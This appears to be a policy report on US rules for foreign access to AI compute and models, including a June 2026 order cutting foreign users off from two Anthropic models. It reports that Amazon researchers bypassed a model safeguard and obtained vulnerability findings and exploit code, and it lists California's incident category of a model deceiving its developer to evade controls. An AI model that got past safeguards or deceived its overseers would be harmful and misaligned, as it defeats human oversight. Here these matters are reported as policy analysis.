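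The penalties came from the emergency powers law. The civil penalty for each violation could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The maximum for a $200 million training contract would have been $400 million. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The department estimated that the whole rule would cost industry between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. Neither figure is very useful. The low one is based on 20 companies each checking 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 checks for the entire American cloud industry, and the high one includes 1,812 telecommunications resellers, most of which, the department admitted, probably do not resell cloud services. The department estimated that each check would take about twenty minutes, but it did not quantify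 the rule's benefits.

The most important part for AI was the report on foreign training runs. A provider would have to file one when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large model with potential uses in hacking. As in export control, knowledge included being aware that something was highly probable, so a provider could not protect itself by choosing not to ask.

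The department gave examples of transactions that companies would have to report. In one, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for using its own computers, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model. In another, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and would have to report the transaction once changes made during training turn the model into a large one.

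The proposal did not set the size threshold for the models it would cover. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* noted that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose. The department intended to publish the technical conditions later and update them as technology changed. This would have helped officials keep up, but companies had to comment on the proposed duty without knowing when it would apply.

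### A foreign run of 2 × 10^26 operations

Suppose the Jakarta company rents a cluster in Virginia to train its own model. The run will take 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the figure in Biden's order. The cluster has a theoretical capacity of exactly 10^20 operations per second, or 100,000 processors that each manage about 10^15.

At full capacity the run would take

2 × 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days.

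Real clusters operate well below their theoretical maximum speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, the run would take 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

If the cluster is in one building and has the required networking, the run meets both of the order's interim conditions. The two parties sign on 3 March, so under the 2024 proposal the provider would have to report by 18 March, 15 days later. If the company had rented through a reseller in Singapore, the reseller would report to the provider by 18 March, and the provider would pass the report to the Commerce Department by 2 April.

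The report would look roughly like this:

| Required information | Entry for the Jakarta company |
|---|---|
| Customer and ultimate beneficial owner | The company's name, any other names it trades under, and the people who own or control it |
| Address and legal home | Its head office, the country whose law it is organised under, and the place the request came from |
| Payment | Bank account, card or cryptocurrency wallet, with transaction identifiers |
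| Contact details | Email address and telephone number |
| Access records | Internet addresses used to manage the account, with dates and times |
| Size of the run | 2 × 10^26 operations |
| Dates | Expected start and finish, for example 1 April and 29 May |
| Training practices | Among other things, the model of processor used |
| Security | How the weights will be stored and protected, and any serious breaches in the past four years |

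The form has no line for the model's purpose or intended users. The department could ask for this information, and the provider would then have 15 days to answer. The company would not need permission to start training. If it began on the day it signed, it could be a quarter of the way through before the first report was due.

A company could have avoided the report by renting a smaller cluster. With 50,000 processors, the theoretical capacity falls to 5 × 10^19 operations per second, which is below the order's second condition. At 40 per cent of capacity, the same run would take about 116 days. The model would be just as large, but under the interim test nobody would have had to report it. The department could have closed this gap when it set its own conditions, and it would have had good reason to, since two extra months is a short delay for a developer that wants to avoid reporting.

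### Quarterly reports from developers

In September 2024 BIS proposed to make its survey of American developers permanent. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required a company to email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Anyone acquiring a cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second would have had to do the same. Either condition was enough, unlike in the interim test for foreign customers.

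A company would have to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop sending the emails.

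BIS's questions to developers had to cover training and its security, who owned and possessed the model weights, the results of red-team tests, and other information about safety or national security risks. The question about weights would have revealed any foreign company that held a copy, and the last category was broad enough for BIS to ask about dangerous foreign users. But BIS did not propose to ask about customers, so a developer with a million API customers abroad would not have had to name any of them or say how many there were.

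The choice of law helps explain this, because BIS was acting under the Defense Production Act and presented the reports as a study of American industry. It wanted to know how many companies could build such models, whether the armed forces could rely on the models, and how well developers protected them from attack. BIS mentioned the danger that foreign adversaries would use the models to develop weapons, but it planned to study it through the developers' own tests, which show what a model can do, not who is using it.

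The proposal would have been a light burden compared with most regulation. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It promised to keep the answers confidential, but acknowledged that they were extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store them. This was probably a more serious problem than the reporting work, because a single government office would have held details of the security arrangements at every leading American developer.

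### A licence for the weights

The last measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (usually called the AI Diffusion rule), went much further than requiring a report. BIS issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes the rule's purpose as impeding American adversaries from developing advanced models. One part of the rule required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any buyer in any country, with some exceptions, and the other part dealt with models.

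BIS created a new entry on the export control list, 4E091, for model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It did not cover open-weight models. The threshold was the same as in Biden's order, but exporting the weights of a closed model above it now required the government's permission.

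The chance of getting permission depended on the destination. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* lists 18 foreign partners for which BIS would presume approval, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France and Germany. BIS would presume denial for everywhere else, unless one of the rule's exceptions applied. The list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, which belongs to both the EU and NATO, was not on it, so a buyer in Warsaw would probably have been refused the weights.

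The new entry covered only model weights, so under BIS's older cloud-computing opinions a developer could have kept selling API access to customers in Indonesia or Poland without a licence. The new control would have applied if the developer had copied the weights to a data centre in Indonesia to give customers there faster service.

This made the rule narrower than its reputation suggests. Developers of closed models rarely sell the weights, so the licence would mostly have governed where American companies put their own copies. The rule also added a "foreign direct product" rule for AI models. Rules of this kind extend American export law to items made abroad with American technology.

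There was a reasonable case for controlling weights in this way. Nobody can recall a copied file, so any useful check on the recipient has to happen before the transfer. BIS had determined that the controls were necessary for national security, and it paired them with new exceptions intended to ease chip exports to destinations that raised no concerns. Defenders of the controls could also point out that exporters would know in advance which countries were favoured, as they would not under a system of private letters to individual companies.

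The problem was that the same list of favoured countries also shaped the much larger trade in chips. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, saying that it restricted chip exports to some member states and their companies. Washington had put some governments that considered themselves close American allies in a lower class, and many of them could simply look for another supplier in the long run.

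### How the measures ended

According to BIS, exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the AI Diffusion rule. The deadline was 15 May 2025, almost four months after Trump returned to office.

Trump had already revoked Biden's order in January. The official explanation was that American developers needed fewer restrictions. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* recounts that Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January, directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and that the administration's action plan that July promised to get rid of "red tape and onerous regulation". This is a general argument against regulating AI companies, and it leaves open whether the government should know when a foreign company trains a very large model on American machines. The department estimated that a report would take an IaaS provider twenty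 minutes, so the requirement was not much of a barrier to American developers.

The revocation removed the instructions behind the quarterly developer reports, which BIS had not yet made final, and the report on foreign training runs. The identity checks in the January 2024 proposal came from Trump's own 2021 order, so the revocation did not prevent Commerce from finishing them, but it seems never to have done so. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in a database of federal rules, shows no final rule for the proposal.

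The identity checks had been moving slowly long before that, and Trump's deregulation cannot explain the delay under Biden. Commerce missed the original deadline by two and a half years, and after comments closed in April 2024 the Biden administration had almost nine months to finish the rule. Industry opposition may have contributed to the delay, as may the awkwardness of covering a student's rented server and a frontier training run in one rule.

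On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. It also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, which was largely what the allies had been saying.

The announcement did not repeal the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS said it would publish a formal notice in the Federal Register and later issue a replacement rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The entry for model weights stayed on the control list for another 18 months. A developer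 that sent weights abroad during that time was relying on the government's promise not to enforce the rule.

BIS was still concerned about who was using American technology. On the day of the announcement it issued three guidance documents, including one that warned companies about the consequences of letting American AI technology help to train or run Chinese models. Kessler and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had both recently said they wanted much higher penalties for breaking export controls, especially where China was involved, according to Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) had predicted in January that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. That prediction was right, since the remote-access rule of November 2026 again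 made exporters ask who would be using their chips.

The government's approach to models became more selective. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the later Order 14409, describes federal policy as relying largely on voluntary testing, existing agency powers and partnerships with companies. It also describes a shift in focus from the safety of the models themselves to protecting them from outside threats such as cyberattacks. Under such a policy, officials have no routine source of information about foreign users, so they have to improvise when a particular model alarms them.

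Order 13984 appears to remain in force. A January 2025 presidential order on cyberattacks, which the president sent to Congress as the White House's *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, still cited it as part of the law on the cyber emergency. Order 13984 places no duty on any cloud company today, and Commerce cannot use the special measures because its identity rules never became final. But the Commerce Secretary probably would not need a new presidential order to revive the 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

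## Why did Washington cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, and why did it relent?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the Commerce Department was not enforcing any rule about who abroad could use American models. Three days later it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The department let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the order entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic had promised, among other things, to report malicious activity to the government. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that no earlier export control had targeted specific AI models.

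Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Trusted Glasswing partners | The general public |
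| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | US organisations on a government list, including their foreign staff | No customers |
| 1 July | A set of US organisations, with other partners to follow in consultation with the government | Users worldwide |

### The order of 12 June

The order was an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such letters usually concern particular buyers, as Just Security explains, but Lutnick's was far broader. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

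The order covered foreign companies, such as the software company in Jakarta. Through the deemed-export rule, it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including a Canadian working in Chicago on a temporary visa and Anthropic's own foreign researchers in San Francisco. It did not cover US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal powers that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get them. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis for this concern. But the second power concerns a short list of countries, and Lutnick applied it to the whole world, so Anthropic needed a licence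 even to serve customers in countries such as Norway.

The procedure for imposing interim controls includes consultation between agencies and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that procedure. They also asked what evidence the department had, who would decide when to restore access, and whether other developers could expect similar letters.

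Lutnick also treated API access as an export, although BIS's three cloud-computing opinions were still on the agency's website. He could not easily argue instead that a dangerous answer is itself controlled technology, because, as Harvard Law Review points out, he restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers might help someone build.

The legal basis for the order was stronger for any foreign employees who could access the weights themselves. Rozenshtein noted that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

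### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, and the order took effect immediately. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). To keep serving Americans, the company would have had to work out which of its users were foreign in those few hours.

Anthropic could not have complied with the order just by blocking foreign countries. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, and a person abroad can appear to be in the country by using a virtual private network, a cheap service that disguises a computer's location. Account records would not have helped much either. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that users sign up with an email address and a registration form that does not ask for nationality.

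Anthropic could have started asking users their nationality, but it could not have detected false answers from a form alone. A reliable check would have required it to collect and verify passports or residence permits from users of a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told users to expect "to have to prove your citizenship", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

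Business customers posed a further difficulty because Anthropic might know that an account belonged to a New York bank but not which employees used it or what citizenship they held. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that foreign staff could also reach a model indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents that send requests to it. Other customers bought access through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the models for "all users in all regions".

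Anthropic faced penalties for serving foreign nationals and had no reliable way to identify them, so it could only be sure of complying by serving nobody. Banks check identity documents every day, and Anthropic could probably have built a similar system given some months, so R Street goes a little far in calling compliance "completely impossible". But the system would have cost a great deal and turned away many Americans who didn't have their papers to hand, and an American user could still have forwarded the answers to anyone.

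### What officials feared

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns about the model to senior officials, who were reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

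Rozenshtein reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks claimed that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the weakness made a cyberweapon operable. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the weakness.

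A source at Anthropic gave Axios a different account of that Friday, saying the government called at 1 pm, cited a national security threat without elaborating, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official told Axios that the two sides had already been talking for hours. Both accounts could be true if the earlier talks were vague, but neither side has published a record of them.

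Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaw narrow and said the vulnerabilities the company had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

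Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result. But other people could repeat them, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). If the tests are right, foreigners cut off from Fable 5 could still get the tested capability from a Chinese model.

Officials could fairly answer that they did not know this on 12 June. Fable 5 had been public for three days, it had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and someone had just got past one of its safeguards. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes this case for the government, arguing that the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

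That is a good argument for a short pause, but not for a rule about nationality, because the order, taken literally, left Americans free to exploit the same weakness. Lutnick probably chose an export control because it was the quickest power he had. A law allowing the government to suspend an unsafe model would have fitted the stated concern better, and Anthropic had called for such a power days earlier. Anthropic wanted a transparent process with clear standards, and complained that this order had neither.

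Anthropic and the government also distrusted each other before the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which could limit its work for federal agencies, and Anthropic sued, as Frenkel and Swanson recount. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

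Some observers therefore suspected punishment. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable abilities, which supports this suspicion. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and within two weeks officials were restricting OpenAI as well. A hurried reaction, made worse by bad relations, seems more likely than a planned reprisal, though the department has not published enough to settle the question.

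### Customers and allies

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could move their work to Claude Opus 4.8. This was harder for companies whose software automatically used the newest model, because they had to find and redirect every tool that called Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check the substitute against their own contracts and data rules before switching.

Legion LegalTech, a small American company that was a Fable 5 customer and had employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on whether API access can be an export, so the government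 remains free to argue that it can.

The shutdown hurt allied governments mainly in cyber defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The order made no exception for allies. British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards before launch.

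Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to turn off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The immediate economic damage in Europe was probably small because, as IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* pointed out, hardly any company could have built its business on models that had only just come out. The article called the shutdown an unprecedented warning, since a foreign government had ended a service "at the stroke of a pen". Customers deciding whether to depend on the next American model can reasonably worry about another shutdown.

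### Approved organisations first

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to a new letter. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

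Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because of its customers. It had a short list of users that officials could easily review, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone with an email address. Lutnick also included foreign staff, which removed the requirement in the original order that was impossible to meet. Anthropic now had to know which organisation it was serving, but no longer the citizenship of each person there.

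This was much closer to a KYC check than the June order had been, though the government had chosen the acceptable customers itself. The same approach would have worked poorly for Fable 5, because a department can approve a few dozen power companies and banks but not hundreds of millions of individual people.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic dealt with the specific weakness by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and the old ones, whose supposed weakness had led to the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

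With the fix, the classifier also flags more harmless programming requests. CyberScoop judged that the fix would probably make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report, quotes the three commitments in the letter. Anthropic published a longer description of its plans the same day. The commitments and the plans correspond roughly as follows.

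| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | Nearest promise in Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks proactively | Investigate significant ways round the safeguards quickly, and watch the main channels for reporting them day and night |
| Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them |
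| Inform the government of any malicious activity | Notify officials of significant misuse patterns, and share threat reports before publishing them |

The promise to report malicious activity matters most for foreign customers. The June order had tried to bar all foreigners in advance. Under the new arrangement, the Jakarta company can use Fable 5 without a licence or a nationality check, but Anthropic may report it to the American government if it does something malicious. This amounts to a notification duty, although it comes from a bargain with one company rather than a published rule.

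Anthropic had little choice but to bargain. It could not comply with the order and keep selling its best models, and the order had no end date. The company had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier. In the letter of 26 June, as quoted by Axios, Lutnick mentioned one commitment by Anthropic, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Four days later there were three commitments, and the one on releases now extended to future models.

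The government had reasons to settle too. Lutnick's stated reason was that Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination" with officials to address the risks. Rozenshtein had predicted that the administration would want a quick end because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The department would also have had to defend a weak legal theory in public, in response to the lawsuit and questions from Congress, though nobody has shown that this influenced Lutnick. In return for a promise of information the department could use, he gave up control over individual users, which it had no practical way to exercise.

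Officials were still worried about what such models can do. Sobhan reports that on the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

The detailed terms remain undisclosed, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Lutnick's letter refers to "any malicious activity", while Anthropic's announcement refers to "significant" misuse. Under Lutnick's wording, Anthropic would presumably have had to report all 832 banned accounts in its study of cyber misuse, but perhaps only a fraction of them under its own.

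It is also unclear how quickly Anthropic must report, which agency receives the reports, and whether they include customers' names or the text of their requests. The company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, so it would have plenty to report. It is not known whether the promise treats foreign and American users differently, but the published wording does not limit it to foreigners, so the restriction on foreign access may have led to the reporting of Americans as well.

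The sanction for breaking these promises is clearer. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He set no criteria for doing so and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The reporting duty is hard to call voluntary when Anthropic can lose its best product for breaking it, and because the duty is undefined, the safest way to meet it is to report too much.

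### OpenAI's approved customers

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. The request came from the offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

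OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The procedure was informal. OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers, and the officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that approval would go "customer by customer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

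No export control applied here, and the arrangement did not single out foreigners. An American hospital that was not on the list had no more access than the company in Jakarta. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but the government had just forced a competitor's two best models offline. OpenAI said it had expected to stagger the release, though not to need approval for each customer.

Altman objected to that part in particular. He wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI said in its launch announcement that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners" who need them, but it accepted the limits as a short-term step towards a general release in the following weeks.

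Altman's distinction is useful because anyone can dispute a test result that shows a model is dangerous, but a company left off a list of approved customers has nothing to dispute unless officials publish their criteria, which they had not done. Ball called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. It was also hard to reconcile with the voluntary review framework that President Trump had ordered on 2 June, since his order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

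## What must American AI companies and data centres check and report now?

As of December 2026, no standing federal rule requires an American developer to tell the government who its foreign API customers are. Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity, but its promise doesn't bind other developers. Developers must not serve sanctioned customers or certain military customers, and California requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents.

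The duties on supplying computing power are heavier than those on selling a model's answers. On 19 November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies. A data centre in Malaysia may now have to trace who owns its tenants' parent companies, while a developer in San Francisco can generally sell answers to the same tenants after screening their names.

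| Rule in force | What it covers | What the company must check | What it must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions | Models and computing power | Whether the customer or its owners are under sanctions | Frozen property and refused transactions |
| BIS lists and military rules | Mostly goods, software and technology, with some services | Who the customer is and what it will do | Details in a licence application, if it needs a licence |
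| California's SB 53 | Models | The model's own dangers | Critical safety incidents |
| BIS's November 2026 rule | Advanced chips | Customers' headquarters and ultimate parents, and how much computing they get | Details in a licence application; monthly reports on some exempt shipments |

### Checks that apply to every customer

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs American sanctions. Its rules cover services as well as goods, so they apply whether or not a model's answer counts as an export. A developer may not sell API access to anyone on OFAC's blocking list. It also may not serve most customers in a country under a full embargo, such as North Korea, unless OFAC has authorised that kind of service.

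The developer also has to check who owns a corporate customer. OFAC treats a company as blocked if people on its list together own half of it or more. If one sanctioned businessman owns 30 per cent of a software firm in Dubai and another owns 25 per cent, the firm is blocked even if it is not on any list itself. OFAC can fine a seller that did not know a customer was blocked, so large companies usually run names through screening software before they take payment.

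BIS keeps its own lists, the best known of which is the Entity List. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company goods, software or technology that fall under the export regulations. Zhipu, whose new open-weight model alarmed the House Homeland Security Committee, is on that list. But the cloud-computing opinions suggest that selling Zhipu API access would not be an export, so the listing alone would not require the American developer to get a licence. Anthropic turns away customers in China under its own policy, which is stricter than the law.

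Most of the rules on military customers have the same limit because they control items, but one section of the export regulations covers what Americans do. An American company needs a licence to support the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries, and "support" includes performing a service. The section also covers help with missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A developer that learned its customer was a Chinese signals-intelligence unit would therefore have to stop serving it. A naval laboratory working on an anti-torpedo system, like the one in Anthropic's September report, may fall outside the section.

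None of these rules requires a developer to ask customers for a passport or a company register entry. A developer that screens names, blocks internet addresses in embargoed countries and acts on obvious warning signs has probably done what the authorities expect of an ordinary seller. These measures would not have stopped the Alibaba-linked accounts, because their operators used false names.

### What model developers report

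OFAC's rule on rejected transactions is the closest thing in federal law to a general requirement to report foreign customers. An American company that rejects a transaction because completing it would break sanctions generally has to tell OFAC within ten business days, and must keep its records for ten years. No one has to tell the federal government about a foreign customer that passes sanctions screening, however much it buys.

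President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 made the federal review of frontier models voluntary, so a developer can decline it without breaking a rule. The review concerns what a model can do, and it gives officials no legal right to the developer's customer list.

Voluntary cooperation and legal compulsion can still be hard to separate in practice, because a company that fears an export order has little freedom to refuse a request. While cooperating voluntarily over GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent officials the names of the customers it proposed to serve. Defenders of a voluntary system can point out that testing started without waiting for Congress, and that developers can share sensitive results more freely than they would under threat of a fine.

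State law does impose binding reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The law counts four kinds of incident:

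- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk here means a danger that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through certain means, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack by the model.

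The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law does not require separate information about customers, so the report would mention a foreign customer only if the customer was part of the incident, for example by using the model to make a weapon. Most of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse would not have qualified as incidents. Even if a foreign government stole a model's weights, the theft would not count as the first kind of incident until somebody was hurt.

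New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it deals with safety incidents and not customers, but it gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. Opponents of such laws argue that a developer should not have to follow different rules in each state, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Their argument is stronger against 50 different safety standards than against two incident reports, which a company could largely write from the same facts.

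### How Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

The rules on computing power have tightened in stages. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which is BIS's list of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The requirement therefore covers a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia.

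BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule. This left some companies unsure whether the older licence requirement still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A year later, BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

On 13 May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement about cloud companies that rent out chips for training AI models. It warned that exporters may need a licence to supply these companies if they know two things: that the chips will be used to train a model for a business based in China or another D:5 country, and that the model will serve a weapons of mass destruction programme or a military intelligence service. The warning also covered chips already installed abroad and Americans who helped with the training.

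The BIS guidance explained how its existing weapons and intelligence rules could apply to a training run. It gave cloud companies a reason to ask Chinese customers what they were building, but the companies could usually keep serving a customer that said it was building, for example, a shopping assistant.

In January 2026 BIS agreed to judge licence applications for sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China case by case, if the parties met certain conditions, including customer checks on remote access. It kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so on paper a company in China had a better chance of getting a licence for an H200 than its own subsidiary abroad.

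The subsidiary could rent the chips instead. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*, companies such as Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, then sold their computing capacity to Chinese technology groups.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS now requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule applies wherever abroad the data centre is, and officials judge applications case by case. Unlike the May 2025 guidance, the rule does not require any link to weapons or intelligence work. BIS's reason is that a company can use this much computing power to train or run models that support such work later.

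Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt no matter how many chips they use. BIS says that they "do not pose the same national security threat".

In the text, BIS uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary. The new term does not limit the rule to machines more intelligent than people.

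American export law normally does not cover a foreign-made product if its American content is small enough. That exemption does not apply under this rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator can't avoid the rule by buying servers that a Malaysian company assembled around American chips.

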